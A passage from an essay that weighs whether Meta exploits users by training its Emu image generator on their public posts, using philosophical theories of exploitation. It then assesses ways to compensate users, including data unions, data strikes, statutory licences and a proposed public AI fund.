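That argument supports a charge of exploitation better than any definition of work does. Its first premise requires only that users made something useful, which is true of the beach photo and the boiler comment, but barely true of a like.

### Each post adds almost nothing

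Meta could have left out the beach photo without making Emu noticeably worse. An older economic account, held by A. C. Pigou and Joan Robinson, says that an employer exploits workers by paying them less than their marginal product, the amount by which output would fall without them. By that account, if the photo's marginal value is zero, zero is a fair price for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this rule can require different pay for the same work, and that one person's fair wage can rise because a colleague has left. In the lighthouse example, any two of the three photographers' collections are enough for a $90 model, so each collection has a marginal value of zero when all three are available. If Ana withdraws hers, Ben's and Cal's become worth $90 each, though neither has taken another picture. The developer would then owe them $180 for a model worth $90.

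Derek Parfit made a more general point about tiny contributions in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined many people each pouring a pint of water into a cart, which carries it to just as many thirsty, wounded men in the desert. No single pint makes a noticeable difference to any of the men, but together the pints relieve a great deal of suffering. By the same reasoning, Meta can't dismiss the contribution of a billion photos on the grounds that each one adds very little.

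This reply works only if the photos mattered as a group. Meta presumably benefited somewhat, or it wouldn't have used them, but it might have been able to build an image generator nearly as good as Emu without them, using web pictures and licensed stock photos.

### The free service as payment

Users don't pay money for Instagram or Facebook, and if the service counts as payment for their photos, most of them have done very well.

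But that bargain predates generative AI. Users got the service and Meta got to show them advertisements, which was already profitable enough. Suppose a café gives poets free coffee because their readings bring in customers, and ten years later the owner releases recordings of the readings as an album. The coffee was for bringing in customers, so telling a poet that it was worth more than her track would be a poor answer if she objected to the album.

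Meta could say that its bargain with users was never so specific. Its terms said it would use posts to improve its products, and it added many free features over the years. This argument has some force, and more for recent posts. Someone who opens an account in December 2026, knowing about the training, can reasonably regard it as part of what she gives Meta for the service, but the student who posted a graduation photo in 2009 could not have seen it that way.

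Meta also lets people use its AI assistant for free. But people who have never posted a photo can use it too, so it isn't payment for contributing.

Even a service worth hundreds of dollars a year might be unfair payment. Susser argues in *Exploitation in the Platform Age* that a voluntary exchange can benefit both sides and still be wrong. His test is roughly whether people accept unfair or degrading terms only because they lack decent alternatives, and whether the company could provide the same benefits on better terms. Meta could afford a few cents per user. It is less clear that users lacked a decent alternative, since many could have made their accounts private.

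The way two sides divide the gains from an exchange doesn't show whether one is exploiting the other. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets nearly all the gain from buying the water, but it would be absurd to conclude that she is exploiting the seller. Facebook's American users may also get the larger share of the gains, but that wouldn't show that Meta isn't exploiting them. The median American user valued a year of Facebook at about $456, while Meta's entire revenue in 2023 was about $44 per Facebook user worldwide, and several times that per American user.

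Meta's defenders might also argue that the company had no duty to run Instagram, so running it on these terms can't be worse than not running it. Philosophers call this the non-worseness claim, and most who write about exploitation are sceptical of it. Even if it is correct, it covers only deals that both sides agree to and that harm nobody else. Training on old posts may meet neither condition, because users probably didn't agree to it and image generators may take work from illustrators who never used Instagram.

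### Whether the argument needs a lack of consent

Meta can respond to the fourth premise by arguing that users accepted its terms. One reply, which the Prindle Institute's *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?* also makes, is that users couldn't have known what they were accepting. That reply is strong for old posts and much weaker for recent ones.

The use of posts could still be called exploitation if users had consented to it. Sweatshop workers usually agree to their wages, and many people still think the factory owner exploits them. A lack of consent is a separate complaint that makes the use more objectionable.

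### Copying costs the user nothing

The owner of the beach photo still has it, and her friends can still see it. If Meta has gained and she has lost nothing, it is hard to say what is unfair about the use.

People benefit from each other's efforts all the time without owing anything. A café does better because the woman across the road has planted a beautiful front garden. A builder charges the normal price to repair a house that an arsonist burned down, and so profits from a crime without exploiting the victim. The Prindle Institute considers a teacher whose essay on how to write philosophy shapes everything her students write afterwards. Owning the essay doesn't make her the owner of their later work. Anyone defending the fifth premise has to explain how Meta's use differs from these cases.

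One possible answer is that a use can be wrong without doing any damage. Arthur Ripstein's "Beyond the Harm Principle" (2006) imagines a stranger who enters your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves everything as he found it. You have lost nothing, but he has wronged you, because you have the right to decide who sleeps there. The example helps critics of Meta only if users have a similar right to decide who trains AI on their public photos. Someone who thinks training is like looking at a picture and learning from it will deny that users have this right.

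Another answer is that the use leaves some people worse off. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) notes that creators often get no compensation when their work is used for training, while facing more competition from generated content. An image generator can make the sort of picture a small hotel might once have commissioned from a wedding photographer, though it can't photograph a wedding.

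Competition alone doesn't normally wrong anyone, since a talented newcomer could fairly take the same commission. The photographer's grievance is that Meta used her pictures, among others, to build the competitor. Yet she would have lost the hotel's business even if Meta had left hers out, because everyone else's pictures would have been enough to build it. Like the lighthouse photographers, creators have a much stronger complaint as a group than as individuals.

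Paying creators might not repair the damage and could make it worse (*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, 2026). For example, payment could encourage people to supply better data, which would make the models better substitutes for their work.

The fifth premise is therefore too broad. A more defensible version is that a company takes unfair advantage of people if it profits without their agreement from what they made and also competes with them, or if it relies on power they can't realistically resist. This covers the wedding photographer and many illustrators, but probably not most people who post holiday photos.

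### Wertheimer and the fair price

Theories of exploitation differ on what makes an advantage unfair, and on whether Meta's use of posts is exploitation. In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed that a fair price is what something would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side could take advantage of the other's ignorance or of any special pressure the other was under. By this standard, the man who sells water for $1,000 exploits the buyer, because in a competitive market a second seller would have undercut him.

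The real market for users' data is very different from Wertheimer's, in which many developers would bid for photos and users would know what training involved. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues describe the dominant platforms as monopsonists, buyers with so little competition that they can largely set the price.

The price of an ordinary photo would probably still be very low. In noyb's survey, 7% of Germans wanted Meta to train on their data. If only that share of users were willing to sell, and they owned 7% of 200 billion public images, they would have 14 billion to offer, more than twelve times what Emu needed. Competition among them would keep the price down for everyone else. So on Wertheimer's account, Meta may have exploited the owner of the beach photo, but only by a few cents. It may have underpaid someone with rare or highly skilled pictures by much more.

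Wertheimer's conditions may be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that knowing more than the other side isn't always unfair, since that is what universities charge students for. When people posted photos in 2012, Meta didn't know about image generators either, so it wasn't taking advantage of their ignorance. Any unfair advantage in information would have arisen later, when Meta trained Emu and knew what it was doing with the photos but most users did not.

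### The Marxian account of unreturned labour

Marx thought that workers, who own no factories or land, let capitalists keep part of what they produce because they would otherwise starve. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that this theory, despite appearances, doesn't depend on the idea that labour is the source of all value, which most economists have abandoned. In his view, even if workers don't create value, they create the products that have value, and capitalists take some of the value of those products. Cohen's version suits training data better because it doesn't depend on how long a photo took to make.

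Some Marxian economists compare hours instead. On their view, people are exploited if they do more labour than it took to make the things they consume. Applied to Facebook alone, the comparison gives a strange result. Meta had about 67,000 employees at the end of 2023. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, then the labour per Facebook user was

67,000 × 2,000 ÷ 3.05 billion = 0.044 hours, or about two minutes and 40 seconds a year.

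Anyone who spent longer than that on posting gave more labour than she got back from Meta's staff. But other users made most of what she enjoyed on Facebook, and their hours should count too. A volunteer moderator who gives up her evenings then clearly puts in more than she gets out, while someone who only reads gets more than he gives, mostly from other users. So the method counts the moderator as exploited, but it doesn't clearly show that Meta is the exploiter.

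John Roemer, an economist who reworked Marx's theory, tested for exploitation by asking whether a group would be better off, and the other side worse off, if the group withdrew from the arrangement. In his test for feudal exploitation, the group leaves with only what it already owns, as serfs might have left their lord and kept their land. The American college students who would have paid for everyone to give up Instagram would apparently have been better off withdrawing together, and Meta would surely have been worse off. Roemer also required that the exploiting group dominate the other, which the students' answers don't establish. Such a complaint would be about Instagram itself and would apply even if Meta had never trained a model.

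Users also don't need Instagram to survive, so the compulsion Marx described is mostly missing. The philosopher Will Kymlicka objected that compulsion isn't essential, because an employer can underpay someone who has a safety net and works only for extra spending money. That seems right, but a theory that drops compulsion needs another way to tell exploitation from a hobby that somebody else profits from.

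Fairwork's *Varieties of Exploitation* notes that Marx was mainly concerned with unpaid labour time in production but also recognised secondary forms of exploitation. His examples included landlords and moneylenders, who take money from workers without employing them. Meta is more like a landlord than a factory owner to most of its users, except that it takes data and attention instead of rent.

### Vrousalis and domination

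The philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis sees exploitation as a way of profiting from domination. A powerful person gets someone to act because of that power, and the act enriches the powerful person. On his account, this is exploitation even if the terms are fair.

This account doesn't fit the old posts well. The owner of the beach photo may have chosen Instagram because her friends were there, which gave Meta some power over her. But she didn't know about any AI training, so that power didn't make her accept it. Meta's silence therefore weakens the charge of domination, even though it strengthens the complaint about consent.

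The wedding photographer in 2026 is a much better example. She knows about the training and dislikes it, but she keeps posting because she needs the customers. On Vrousalis's account, Meta could exploit her even if it paid the market rate for every picture, because she would still be giving in to its power over her business. To escape that power, she would need a realistic way to refuse, such as an opt-out that let her keep a public account. Europeans have such an opt-out for future training on their own posts, so a photographer in Cologne has a weaker complaint of this kind than one in Chicago.

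Richard Arneson, another philosopher, objected that using someone's vulnerability isn't wrong unless the terms are unfair. A man who sells a hungry woman a sandwich makes money from her hunger, but he does nothing wrong by charging her the usual price. This objection is good where the buyer can go to the shop next door, but less convincing where one company controls a business owner's access to most of her customers. Even then, many people would say the real problem is the high price she is likely to pay.

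Ferguson's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* reports a study in which people across the political spectrum understood exploitation as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes. Ferguson's own theory requires an unfair gain and a different second condition, that the exploiter believes, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs the other person. Meta can say that it sincerely thought public posts were fair to use. That excuse was stronger when it built Emu than it is now, after three years of complaints from artists, regulators and users.

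### Consent and pay are separate

The charge against Meta combines a complaint that it didn't ask with a complaint that it didn't pay. Either can arise without the other.

| | Paid | Not paid |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed** | A commissioned photographer | A volunteer |
| **Did not agree** | The owner of a house under compulsory purchase | Users, according to the charge against Meta |

A magazine that commissions a photographer gets her agreement and pays her a fee. She could still complain that the fee was too low, but not that the magazine used her pictures without her consent.

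A volunteer who photographs a charity's fun run isn't paid, and usually nobody has wronged her. She knew there was no fee, she could have declined, and she wanted the charity to have the pictures. It would be different if the charity had hinted that she would lose her paid work with them unless she helped.

In a compulsory purchase, a public authority might take someone's house to build a railway and pay the owner its market value. The owner may accept that the price is fair and still be furious, because she didn't want to sell at any price. Governments usually justify this power by citing a public need, and they give owners some way to challenge its use. Meta would find it hard to offer a similar justification, because it is a private company building a commercial product.

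If critics are right that users neither agreed to the training nor received anything for it, users are in the remaining position. In *AI Art is Theft*, Goetze (2024) concludes that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. "Theft" suits the charge better than "exploitation" in one way, because the hiker and the sweatshop worker struck bargains, however bad, while most users whose posts trained Meta's first models never bargained over training. But theft normally deprives the owner of something, and the user who posted the beach photo still has it.

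Surveys often ask only about permission. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or develop AI whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without copyright holders' explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were against it and 4% in favour, while among the practitioners 64% were against and 31% in favour. Loakman and Lin recruited largely through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-swapping site, so the percentages may not hold for people in general. They also don't show how many respondents wanted money, since some might have agreed without pay if a company had asked.

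For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people who work in visual art and design, writing or programming, and treated consent, credit and compensation as separate matters. A photographer might waive a fee if her name appeared beside the picture. Developers would struggle to offer her that, because an image generator draws on a huge number of pictures for each new one, and they can't simply list everyone who is owed credit.

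### What explicit consent would change

Suppose that before training Emu, Meta had clearly asked every user whether it could train an image generator on their public photos, and had told them that it wouldn't pay and that saying no wouldn't affect their account. Anyone who understood this and agreed would have no complaint about permission.

They could still argue about pay, because agreeing to a price of zero doesn't make it fair. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) gives the example of a company that builds a voice synthesis product from thousands of people's recordings. The company keeps most of the money, and the people who were recorded get little or nothing. The paper treats a similar division in healthcare AI, where some people bear the privacy risks and others benefit, as a problem of justice that goes beyond individual consent.

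The strength of the remaining complaint depends on what the user would have lost by refusing. If the owner of the beach photo could have said no and carried on as before, her "yes" looks like a volunteer's gift, though to a very rich company. If Meta had told the wedding photographer to accept the training or lose her account, she would probably have accepted. She could then still say that Meta had exploited her, even though she had given explicit consent.

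If Meta paid users without asking them, the complaint about consent would remain. Even if Meta put two cents, or two dollars, into every user's account, people who object to image generators would still have helped to build one. Neither payment nor a request for permission would help the sister in the beach photo, because both would go to the account's owner.

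## How users could be compensated

Meta could pay each user directly for their posts, negotiate payment with an organisation that represents users, or pay a fee set by lawmakers. Governments could also tax AI companies and share the money among everyone, including people who have never posted.

### Paying each user

Under the simplest scheme, Meta would record which posts it trained on and pay their owners a fixed price for each. At the prices developers pay for photos, most people would get a few cents, and sending the payments to billions of accounts could cost more than the payments themselves.

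Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues blame low pay partly on a lack of buyers. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, so a few companies end up with most of the users and data. Users can't easily take their data to a company that would pay more.

Suppose ten people each have a photo that is worth 10 cents to a developer. One of them would sell for 1 cent, another for 2 cents, and so on up to 10. If many developers competed, they would bid the price up to 10 cents and everyone would sell. A single developer that has to offer everyone the same price, *p* cents, will get *p* photos and make a profit of

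*p* × (10 − *p*) cents.

Profit is highest when *p* is 5. The developer buys five photos at half the competitive price, and the other five go unsold, although most of them are worth more to the developer than to their owners. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues say they found evidence of this effect in internal Microsoft data, and cite other economists' findings in a related market.

The theory fits Meta only partly. In theory, a dominant buyer buys less than it would if it faced competition, but Meta pays nothing and can use almost every public post. Its market power may help to explain why users accept a royalty-free licence. But more competition probably wouldn't make beach photos expensive, because they would still be plentiful.

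Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues doubt that competition would be enough. They also want rules that give users ownership of their data, and they raise the idea of a "minimum data wage". A minimum would help people whose data a developer needs. For ordinary photos, a minimum of $1 each might lead Meta to buy from a stock library that charges 2 to 4 cents instead.

Paying per post would also reward people for posting as much as possible. At 2 cents a picture, someone who used an image generator to make a million pictures could earn $20,000. Meta could prevent this by paying only for posts made before it announced the scheme, but then the scheme would not encourage people to supply better captions or rarer material, which was one of the main economic arguments for paying.

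Some critics object to putting a price on privacy at all, because it would give people who are short of money a reason to publish more of their lives and their children's. The economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues described a related problem in "Too Much Data" (2022). One person's data often reveals something about other people, so once enough people have sold theirs, the rest have less privacy left to protect and may sell cheaply too. A low price is therefore poor evidence that people don't care about privacy. The model is about what a platform learns about individuals, so it applies better to a caption about a niece's illness than to a picture of wet sand.

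### Data unions

Users could be paid through a data union, an organisation that bargains over the use of data on behalf of the people who produce it. Members would authorise the union to license their posts, and it would negotiate one contract with Meta and divide the money among them. A "Data Labour Union" for Facebook users started in the Netherlands in 2018, and Quartz later reported that several data unions were arguing for users to be paid. None appears to have won any money from Meta for AI training.

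In their 2025 paper on collective bargaining, Vincent and colleagues argue that, besides securing payment, a contract could restrict what a developer builds with the data or require the developer to report how it uses them. They point out that information is usually either secret or public, and that the companies with the most capital are best placed to profit from public information. A trusted representative could instead hold the information and release it gradually under agreed conditions. They expect developers to benefit as well, because people supply better data when they have a stake in the result.

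Competition law is a serious obstacle to users selling their data collectively, since it generally forbids independent sellers to agree on prices. American law exempts employees' unions, but Instagram users are almost certainly not Meta's employees. Vincent and colleagues therefore want regulators to issue "safe harbor" rules stating that collective selling is lawful. They concede that organised sellers could become a "labor cartel" and harm the market. High prices might, for instance, keep out small developers while Meta could afford to pay. They also suggest letting everyone except the market leaders use some data freely, which could ease this problem.

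A union of Instagram users would have a more basic difficulty, because Meta already has their photos and a licence to use them. Members could threaten to delete the photos or make them private, but Meta would still have everyone else's. If it holds 200 billion public images and needs 1.1 billion, as many as it used for Emu, a union would have to withhold more than

(200 − 1.1) ÷ 200 = 99.45%

of them before Meta ran short. This treats all pictures as interchangeable, which they aren't. People with unusual material could organise on a much smaller scale, and Vincent and colleagues recommend starting with established groups, such as those in medicine, journalism and academia. Their main concern is with organisations that want to be paid for news, science and writing.

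### Data strikes

Researchers call it a data strike when users stop supplying data to pressure a company. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes against a film recommendation system. They used two datasets, one with a million ratings by 6,040 people and the other with 20 million ratings.

In the simulations, strikers delete their ratings but keep using the service as guests. They see films ranked by average rating instead of recommendations based on their own taste. Everyone else gets recommendations from a model trained without the strikers' data. The researchers measured how many of the films that people had rated four or five stars appeared at the top of their lists.

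With all the data, the smaller system found 77.4% of these films. Ranking the films by average rating, without personalisation, found about 76%. When 30% of users went on strike, the system found 76.7%, so the strike removed half of the gain from personalisation. When 37.5% went on strike, accuracy fell to that of a method introduced in 1999.

| Effect of a 30% strike | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
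|---|---|---|
| Benefit of personalisation lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit lost, users who didn't strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

A boycott, in which people also stop using the service, did far more damage. When 30% of users left the smaller system, the share of films it found fell to 53.9% because it could no longer recommend anything to those users.

The second row of the table is the better guide to image generators and chatbots. A recommender needs your own ratings to learn what you like, so strikers damage their own recommendations however much data the company has, whereas an image generator can make you a picture of a beach without your old photos. In the larger film dataset, 77% of users had to strike before the remaining users lost as much as they did in a 30% strike in the smaller one. Even the larger dataset had only 20 million ratings, far less than the data used to train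 a modern model.

Research on language models also suggests that a strike would have little effect. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for a model's prediction error:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ *D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens of training text. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the error is about 1.94. If a strike removed 30% of the text at random, it would be about 1.95. Small differences in this error can matter, but Meta's users supply only part of its training data, so a strike by 30% of them would remove less than this.

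A data strike also may not affect models that have already learned from the data. The film simulations assume that the company deletes the strikers' past ratings and retrains without them. *Data Leverage* (2020) notes that a strike's effect will depend on how well regulation can force companies to retrain or delete their models. Without such a rule, deleting photos today does not change Emu. At best it affects Meta's next model, and the strike may have ended by then.

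Getting enough people to take part would also be hard. The researchers call a 30% strike realistic because surveys in Europe and the United States found that 28% to 35% of consumers had at some point boycotted or bought a product for political reasons. But those people acted at different times and over many causes. Persuading 30% of one company's users to act together is much harder, and the simulations didn't cover how to organise it.

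Strikes by particular groups look more promising. When half of the horror fans in the film data withdrew their ratings, recommendations for the other horror fans lost about seven times as much accuracy as those for everyone else, though the loss was still only 0.24%. Strikes by groups with unusual tastes tended to have effects more concentrated within the group, but a few extreme cases may explain much of that pattern. By analogy, Welsh speakers might be able to make a model noticeably worse at Welsh by withholding their posts. This would mostly harm other Welsh speakers, which could make it hard to recruit them.

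Users can also change their data instead of withdrawing it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes listeners influencing a recommender through coordinated changes to their playlists. Instagram users could try something similar with misleading captions, but their friends would see those captions too.

### Publishers and ordinary users

In December 2025 Meta announced the kind of deal a data union would want, but with publishers. Its commercial agreements with CNN, Fox News, Le Monde, USA Today and others let its assistant use their reporting to answer questions about the news. The deals are mainly for access to current articles, which the assistant needs every day. This gives publishers more leverage than users have, because withholding articles can make Meta's product worse within hours, whereas a user who stops posting leaves years of photos behind.

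The dispute over Meta's 2026 business terms showed that publishers can put pressure on Meta together even without a contract. Tameez reports that on 28 October Meta promised not to change its policies "without a full consultation with industry groups and leaders". US senators from both parties wrote to Zuckerberg asking him to withdraw the terms.

Ordinary users have no industry group for Meta to consult. Organisations such as noyb and Verbraucherzentrale NRW have complained or sued over users' data, but users haven't authorised them to agree a price. Each publisher also has enough at stake to pay a lawyer, whereas a user who stands to gain a few cents has no good reason to spend an afternoon seeking payment, even if users as a group would gain hundreds of millions of dollars.

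The wedding photographer is somewhere in between. She has a livelihood to protect and could join a professional association that already negotiates for people like her. But unlike a publisher, which can keep its articles off Facebook, she needs her pictures on Instagram, where Meta's licence covers them. And a deal between Meta and a publisher doesn't guarantee anything for the freelancers who took the publisher's pictures.

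### Statutory licence fees

In a 1972 article, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways for the law to protect something a person owns. A property rule requires anyone who wants it to get the owner's agreement. A liability rule lets them take it without agreement if they pay a sum that a court or public body sets. Individual sales and data unions need a property rule, because without one users have nothing to bargain with. Under a statutory licence, which is a liability rule, developers could train on copyrighted work without asking and would pay a fee to a collecting society, which would pass it on to the copyright owners.

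This would spare Meta from negotiating with billions of people and would still tie payment to contribution. But it would cover only copyrighted material, so people who only liked posts would get nothing.

The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents film, music, publishing and other creative industries, understands that the options the Australian government is considering include a statutory licence and extended collective licensing. Under extended collective licensing, a collecting society can usually license the work of people who never joined it, unless they opt out.

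On 24 November a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators and rights holders to get paid by AI companies, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, notes that the committee didn't explain how payment would work. The recommendation isn't law, and the government expects to have draft legislation in early 2027. The recommendation is based on creators' contribution, but as Bansal describes it, it concerns companies that train large language models in Australia, so it may not apply to an image generator or to a model that Meta trains in another country.

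Bansal also sees a conflict between payment and permission. Under a payment scheme, developers could train on posts for a price, while a class action that Shine Lawyers is investigating against Meta and other developers would argue that they needed consent. The coalition objects to a statutory licence for a similar reason. It says creators would receive a "miniscule fraction" of the value of their work, and that voluntary deals would end because developers would no longer need them. Its members already sell licences, so they have more to lose than someone who posts holiday photos, for whom even a small fee would be more than she gets now.

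Creators' organisations would rather keep the right to refuse. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, Australia's music rights body, APRA AMCOS, welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. In Britain, a House of Lords committee called in March 2026 for a "licensing first" approach and opposed any new exception allowing use without permission, according to OPI's *House of Lords Calls on Government to Protect British Creators*.

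Meta's users have already given it a royalty-free licence, so Meta could argue that they had given up any statutory fee unless the law said they couldn't. There is a precedent in European law, under which authors and performers who transfer the rental rights in their films or recordings keep a right to fair payment that no contract can remove.

Payments could also be small. A fee of 1% of Meta's 2023 revenue would have raised about $1.35 billion, or 44 cents per Facebook user, before the collecting society deducted its costs. The society would need to know whose work the developer had used. Meta can match a post to an account, but a developer that scraped the same photo from elsewhere may not know who took it. Professionals who register with a society would probably be paid more reliably than everyone else.

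### Taxes and public funds

A public fund avoids the problem of working out who contributed what. On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest American AI companies, which they would pay in shares. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). In the announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office gives the arithmetic behind the proposed payments. At an annual dividend of 5%, a $7 trillion fund would produce

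$7 trillion × 0.05 = $350 billion a year,

or a little over $1,000 for everyone in the country. Large technology companies usually pay out much less than 5% of their share value. To make up the difference the fund might have to sell shares, and it would lose votes with each sale.

Sanders justifies the bill partly by saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and on what tens of millions of people have created. He also justifies it as a means of democratic control over a technology that threatens jobs and privacy. But the payments would not depend on what people contributed. An American who has never posted a photo would get $1,000 a year, while a Brazilian whose photos helped to train Emu would get nothing.

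The payment is almost 3,000 times the highest estimate of what Emu's photos would have cost per Facebook user, which also shows that it isn't a price for posts. It is more like Alaska's payments to its residents, who get a share of the state's oil wealth although they didn't make the oil.

The bill would also force companies to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. If Meta's AI laboratory became a separate company, it would presumably need a contract with Facebook and Instagram to keep using their posts. That would put a price on the posts for the first time, but as in Reddit's deal with Google, the platforms would collect the money.

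Public support for a fund seems strong. About seven in ten Americans surveyed in June said the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to such a fund (Fortune, 2026). Companies have made smaller offers, which *A Share of the Rent* (Cellini, 2026) compares with the bill.

| Plan | What the company would give | Who would benefit | Control for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
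| Sanders's bill | Half its shares | Everyone in America | A public commission would vote the shares |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of its shares | The public | The company would own the fund |
| Stake that OpenAI discussed | 5% of its shares | The US government | No agreed arrangement |
| Elon Musk's pledge | One SpaceX share per child | Children in America | Too few votes to matter |

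None of these plans pays people according to what they contributed. Cellini mainly objects that the companies' offers would not change who controls the companies. Musk has more than 82% of the votes at SpaceX, and giving a share to every American child would reduce that by about a tenth of a percentage point.

### Pay or the right to refuse

People who object to image generators gain little from any of these payments. A statutory licence could leave them worse off, because it might remove whatever right they had to refuse. An opt-in rule would be better for them than money. It would also suit someone willing to let Meta train on her pictures of landscapes but not on those of her children.

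People also need a right to refuse before they can bargain, since nobody pays for permission they don't need. In July 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that artists' control had to include control over "the price and value of their work", and the coalition later quoted this statement back to him.

The right to refuse doesn't by itself lead a company to offer payment. Europeans have been able to object to Meta's use of their public posts to train AI since 2025, and Meta doesn't appear to have offered to pay any of them not to object.
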